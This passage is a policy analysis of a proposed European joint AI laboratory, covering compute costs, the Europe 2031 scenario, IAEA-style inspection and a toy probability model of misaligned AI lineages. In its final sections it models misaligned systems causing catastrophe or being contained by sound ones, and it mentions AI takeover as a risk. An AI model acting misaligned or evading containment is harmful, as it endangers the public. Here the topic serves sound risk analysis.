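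Chinese companies can train large models on domestic chips if they must. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. But using domestic chips is expensive. The Horinger data centre cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 for the Indiana data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic.

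American export decisions can affect a country's computing power more than years of its own chipmaking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Europe has no equivalent of Huawei, so a joint project there would depend even more on American decisions, although ASML's chipmaking machines give European governments some bargaining power.

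Electricity prices are a smaller handicap. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China. But a one-gigawatt data centre costs only $0.9 billion a year to run, compared with $38 billion to build. Even if all running costs tripled, the increase over five years would be $9 billion.

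### How much would be enough

The computing power K that a project needs, in H100-equivalents running all year, depends on the size F of a frontier training run:

K = F / (s × e × 1.26 × 10²²)

Here s is the share of the project's compute used for its main training run, and e is how many times more efficient its methods are than those behind F. The last number is the useful FLOP that one H100 performs in a year at the speed assumed above.

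For the frontier of late 2026, F is about 5 × 10²⁷. An efficient follower that put half its computing into one run (s = 0.5) and needed only a third as much compute as the leaders did (e = 3) would require about 260,000 H100-equivalents. A project with no efficiency advantage that put a more usual 20 per cent into the final run would require about 2 million. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, the cost is between $4.6 billion and $35 billion a year, or roughly €4–30 billion. The values of s and e are guesses, but the upper figure is close to what Anthropic spends.

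The Centre for Future Generations' plan falls within this range. A fully expanded large gigafactory would have less than half the minimum, even if a single developer used all of it. EFAI would need 23 times its current allocation.

However, a project that starts now has to reach the frontier of late 2028. If F triples each year and chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, as they have historically, the project would need between 2.4 million and 18 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of about €22–160 billion a year. Those figures would roughly halve if a developer seven months behind, like the average Chinese model, counted as being at the frontier. Salaries and the cost of serving customers would be extra.

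On these numbers, EFAI has perhaps a 2 per cent chance of reaching the frontier by 2030, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of an important new architecture. The gigafactories might add another 1 or 2 percentage points by giving a European developer a large block of chips. Both figures are rough judgements, but the computing gap is so large that only a very unusual discovery would raise either to 20 per cent.

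Europe as a whole could have enough chips and still have no frontier developer. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal by the economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others for Europe to hold 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. World capacity was about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it triples every year, it will reach about 430 million by the end of 2028, and even the 18 million at the top of the range would be 4 per cent of that. The seven founders of EFAI could pay for the bottom of the range with about €3 billion each a year, provided they let one laboratory have all of it.

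## What scenario writers and critics expect

A joint European project is unlikely to reach the frontier with the chips and money available to it. Those limits leave open what governments would do once it fell behind, and whether anyone would be safer if it succeeded. People who study AI policy have tried to answer these questions, mostly with arguments and in one case with a fictional account of the next five years.

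### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, follows Caroline Dubois, a fictional trade official at the European Commission, from January 2025 to a desperate negotiation in Washington in March 2031. It presents events up to June 2026 as fact, apart from the characters' private lives. Later events are speculative, and invented companies replace the real ones. Atlas is the leading American developer, Zimo the Chinese one and Helios the European one.

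*Europe 2031* has seven authors, including think-tank researchers, an investor and a Google DeepMind researcher. According to its *About* (2026), they did most of the work in their free time, with a little money from the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank where two of them work. They borrowed the format from *AI 2027*, an American scenario, and took advice from people who know the EU's institutions. They tried to make each event follow from trends that were already visible, but they say the story is "not meant to be a prediction".

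The joint laboratory in the story is the Frontier AI Initiative, the Franco-German project that very probably became EFAI. It misses its first deadline because money is short and its advisers can't agree whether to work on language models, a new paradigm or industrial AI. In September 2026 it gets €2 billion, and governments announce four more gigafactories. France and Germany also back a law that would require critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032.

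By 2028 the laboratory has hired some good people and is doing promising work on world models for robots. Atlas notices, starts its own team and hires away four of the laboratory's best researchers by offering them enormous computing budgets. The laboratory also makes progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. This progress makes AI more reliable everywhere but leaves Europe as dependent as before.

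In January 2028 Helios is still only about 18 months behind the American frontier. But AI agents then more than double the speed at which the American companies improve their algorithms, and Helios lacks the chips and models to do the same. France buys 17 per cent of Helios for €15 billion, which values the company at about €88 billion. The gigafactories are still under construction in May 2029.

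Under the counting rule, the European programme in the story has a = 0 and j = 0. The number of leading developers still shrinks. Rising costs push the fourth and fifth American companies further behind, and one of them considers moving its frontier research into a partnership with the leader. In China, the Communist Party orders laboratories to pool their computing power. If Juijn and colleagues are right, N could fall by 2028 without any treaty, and a European project that reached the frontier would join a smaller group than today's.

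In the story, Washington sorts countries into three tiers in 2029 and limits how much frontier AI American companies may sell to the middle tier, which includes most of Europe. European customers lose about half their supply. Two years later, the United States demands control of ASML, and China threatens to restrict its exports if Europe agrees. The story ends with European leaders having to side with one of them or face both alone.

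In the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 plan, Daan Juijn and colleagues argued that a CERN for AI could give Europe the computing infrastructure to build its own frontier models. Juijn and Alex Petropoulos worked on both that plan and Europe 2031, which takes a different view. Its *Summary* (2026) calls it unlikely that Europe can still compete in large language models. It recommends that Europe make itself indispensable by building tens of gigawatts of data centres, partly with American companies but under European jurisdiction. It also proposes a coalition of the Netherlands, Germany and France with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Six of those eight are among the nine founders in MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project, but this coalition would bargain for access to models built by others and would not create a lineage of its own.

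### How far to trust one story

Some of the scenario's predictions can already be checked. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that two days after the scenario's release, the US government told Anthropic to keep its newest model from foreigners and from anyone outside the United States. The article notes that the scenario had no such block until 2029. The error is a bit smaller than that, because in the scenario the best American cyber models already reach Europe months late in 2027. The real laboratory launched about three months after the fictional one was funded, with roughly half the money. These were good guesses, but they covered only the first six months, so they are weak evidence for the scenario's predictions about 2031.

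The later chapters depend on five premises, which Frederike Kaltheuner identifies in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*: AI transforms the economy within years, the frontier's lead lasts, the frontier enriches the companies that own it, it enriches the countries that use it, and Europe can do well in robotics. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be only 17 per cent (0.7⁵). They are surely linked, since very fast progress would make a lasting lead more likely, so the real figure could be a good deal higher, though not above 70 per cent.

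The premise that the leaders' advantage will widen matters most for a joint laboratory. Kaltheuner argues that it goes against the trend, because other developers have been reproducing frontier capabilities within months, with an average gap of three to four months. This argument looks weaker now than it did in July, because the best downloadable models are so far behind the leaders. Still, if followers do keep close, Europe has options that the scenario rules out by having Washington and Beijing ban open weights. It could train smaller models from scratch, adapt open-weight ones, or do both as a hedge. Only the models trained from scratch would form Europe's own lineage, and they would not be at the frontier.

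Kaltheuner also doubts the remedy. For Europe to hold 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2031, it would need about 55 gigawatts, up from 2 today. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024. Europe would also still depend on Washington's promise of access to the models, and in the story Washington cuts off much of that access as soon as chips become scarce. In the epilogue, Caroline argues that so much hardware on European soil would have been too valuable for America to lose. That may be true, but an American company could leave its chips running in Europe and not send the next model there.

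A story of this kind is useful for finding links that policy writers would miss. Few proposals for a public laboratory mention that its first big success might prompt a richer company to hire away its staff. But the writers choose one path of many, and vivid writing makes that path seem more probable than it is. The Centre for Future Generations tried to avoid this problem by writing five scenarios, which differ in how fast AI progresses and how few developers control it. In The Plateau, the models of 2026 still make basic reasoning errors. That plainly didn't happen, so readers can set that scenario aside and focus on the other four, which they couldn't do with a single story.

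### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think a CERN for AI would be a distraction. They want states to agree on "red lines", things that no developer may do, and then to set up an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes.

Their argument depends on which kind of "CERN for AI" is meant. A pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies would make the world safer, but the companies would never agree to it, and even Mistral would resist being merged. A research centre with no power over the companies would not change their incentives. Governments are most likely to fund a third version, a new laboratory, which without a pause would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies. On this view, AI safety lacks enforcement and political will much more than it lacks research,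 so another laboratory that trails the leaders would not help.

No calculation supports the figure of two or three generations, but the compute gap makes it believable. It may even be too low. Juijn and colleagues point out that 18 months was a single generation in 2023 and will be many by 2028, so a laboratory that stayed the same number of months behind the leaders would still fall further behind in generations.

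The usual reply is that the two proposals hardly compete. Inspection appeals to people who work on catastrophic risk, while the CERN idea appeals to European officials who want sovereignty, so cancelling their laboratory would not redirect its budget toward a treaty. Opponents accept this but say they have to keep objecting because the laboratory is getting the Commission's attention and money. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported both proposals. He backed a CERN for AI, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, and has also called for an equivalent of the IAEA.

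Belfield goes further and treats the two as parts of one system. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a $15,000 grant for his work on it. The agency would let countries import large numbers of AI chips only if they had signed up to verifiable rules on safe computing, and the joint laboratory would take over frontier training. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also has the agency harmonise and monitor national regulation. Combining the two suits an exclusive project, which needs inspectors to make sure that nobody else is training frontier models. A laboratory like EFAI does not require anyone else to stop training, so it has no particular need for inspectors, and the charge of distraction is stronger in its case.

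The IAEA started work in 1957, before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. People who want red lines first often cite this history as if the treaty set the rules and the IAEA then checked them. The actual order is rather encouraging for an AI agency, since it could start small and gain powers later. Ozone protection fits the red-lines argument better. Governments agreed on a framework in 1985 and on actual limits two years later, and then kept tightening them.

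Inspection has a mixed record. Lawfare reviews how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and warns that any AI version must address the difficulties they faced. Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013 but kept using them. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage proposes giving inspectors access to the largest data centres and the chip supply chain, but doubts that this would be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Even when inspectors find that a state has broken a rule, other governments still have to decide how to respond. AI adds a further difficulty, because a stolen copy of a finished model is harder to find than a building full of chips.

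### Would Washington join a coalition?

MacAskill tentatively judges that an international project is feasible and desirable. In January 2026, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discussed on Forethought's podcast which membership and voting rules might make an American-led coalition viable. In its written work, Forethought recommends asking for very little. It argues that the modest terms in MacAskill's plan would also make the project less likely to become bureaucratic.

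MacAskill reached this view by comparing a coalition with the alternatives. Having allies on the board would guard against dictatorship. However, more people would have access to the secrets, and a slow, clumsy organisation might fall behind its competitors or make a mistake that leads to an AI takeover. He also worries about how unusual such a regime would be, and he isn't sure that it is better than well-regulated private companies. Forethought published the details partly so that a worked-out design would exist if political sentiment suddenly changed, and it doesn't currently plan to continue the research.

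Belfield, who also favours an American-led project, considers it the least feasible of his options. The June order to Anthropic supports his view, since a government that denies foreigners access to a finished model seems unlikely to give them votes on the next one. But the order gives them a stronger motive to organise, and MacAskill would like them to form their coalition before they approach Washington.

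He has also proposed that, when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds, the United States pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on what comes next. This would need no joint laboratory, and every lineage would survive the pause. Forethought concedes that the enforcement and technical details might not work. A month is also very short, since Intelsat's founders needed two years to settle the simpler question of how to divide telephone traffic.

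### What one more lineage does to the risk

None of these judgements settles whether the world should want another lineage. The invented 10 per cent chance of misalignment, used earlier to compare one exclusive project with five developers, can also show what a fourth competitor would do. With N independent lineages,

P(at least one is misaligned) = 1 − 0.9ᴺ

P(all are misaligned) = 0.1ᴺ

The first is the risk if one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and the second is the risk if a single sound system can always contain the rest. The actual risk is probably in between, so the last two rows of the table add assumptions about containment.

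| | One lineage | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is misaligned | 10% | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| All are misaligned | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe, if sound systems together contain bad ones 75% of the time | 10% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Catastrophe, if each sound system has its own 50% chance of containing them | 10% | 7.5% | 5.1% |

A joint laboratory that increases the number of laboratories from three to four raises the risk by about 7 percentage points if one bad system is enough. If sound systems always win, it lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a much smaller absolute change.

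The two rows on containment differ in whether extra sound systems help. In the upper row they don't, perhaps because they would all notice and miss the same attacks. The fourth lineage then mainly adds another system that can go wrong, and it makes the world safer only if containment works more than 98.8 per cent of the time. In the lower row, each sound system gets a separate attempt at containment, and a success rate of about 22.5 per cent per attempt is enough to justify the fourth lineage. Anyone who wants a European lineage as a safeguard should therefore be able to say what it would catch that the existing ones would miss.

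Going from three lineages to one is different. If containment works equally well regardless of the number of lineages, three are safer than one when it works more than 63 per cent of the time. A person could oppose both an exclusive project and a fourth competitor without contradiction.

Inspection leaves the number of lineages unchanged and tries to make each one safer. By the same calculation, if one bad system is enough to cause disaster, merging three lineages that each carry a 10 per cent risk into one lowers the total risk from 27.1 to 10 per cent. To match that, inspectors would have to cut each lineage's risk from 10 to 3.5 per cent. Both a cut of that size and a merger of today's leaders would be difficult to achieve.

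Real lineages are not independent. Suppose half of each lineage's 10 per cent risk of misalignment comes from a flaw that all developers share, such as one in a common training method. With three lineages, the chance that all are misaligned rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and adding a fourth barely reduces it. The chance that at least one is misaligned falls from 27.1 to 19.2 per cent, because failures tend to occur together. Shared flaws therefore weaken the case for a spare lineage but also make adding one less dangerous.

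In the extreme case, the fourth developer copies a model from one of the other three. The copy fails exactly when the original fails, so all the figures are the same as with three developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind *AI 2027*, applies the same reasoning to copies inside a company. He told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" would be deciding almost everything.

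A laboratory far behind the frontier doesn't belong in the table either. Its model may be too weak either to cause a catastrophe or to stop one. In the ransomware wave that Juijn and colleagues imagine for 2027, the public bodies that pay ransoms are those that bought only European AI, because a trustworthy model that is 18 months old can't keep out an attacker with a newer one.

### An extra competitor or a source of safety research

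So far each lineage's chance of misalignment has been fixed at 10 per cent, but a fourth developer could change that. If its arrival made everyone hurry, and each lineage's chance rose to 12 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would be 40 per cent. If it brought safety research that everyone adopted, each lineage's chance would have to fall to 7.6 per cent to match the 27.1 per cent overall risk from the original three.

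A public laboratory that stays behind the frontier can reduce risk more easily, because it adds no dangerous system and anything it teaches the leaders is a gain. If its research cut each leader's risk from 10 to 9 per cent, the total risk would fall from 27.1 to 24.6 per cent. On safety grounds alone, the laboratory that critics dismiss as two or three generations behind might do more good than one that catches up.

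The racing argument is also weaker for a project that is far behind. Developers worry about whoever is a few months behind them, and in the story nobody at Atlas worries about Helios. The laboratory's ideas are a bigger problem than its models. The Initiative's world models finally make robots work, and Atlas benefits because it hired the researchers. Open publication would have had much the same effect. Research on interpreting models is safer to share than research on making them more capable, although the two can be hard to tell apart in advance.

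Supporters such as the Centre for Future Generations expect a public laboratory to use its freedom to work on AI that people can trust. That is plausible if politicians don't interfere. But the think tank's *Frontier AI Initiative* argues for putting groundbreaking research ahead of near-term capabilities while also warning that the cost of frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and will soon shut newcomers out. A director who hears both messages from ministers will be tempted to build a frontier model before doing the research.

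Governments could also want a laboratory as a check on the leading companies, since people who have trained large models know where to look for problems in other developers' models. They may not need their own line of frontier models for that. Britain's AI Security Institute tests other developers' models and has never had a frontier model of its own. Juijn and colleagues recall that when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, it invited the institute to test it and gave no European firm or government access.
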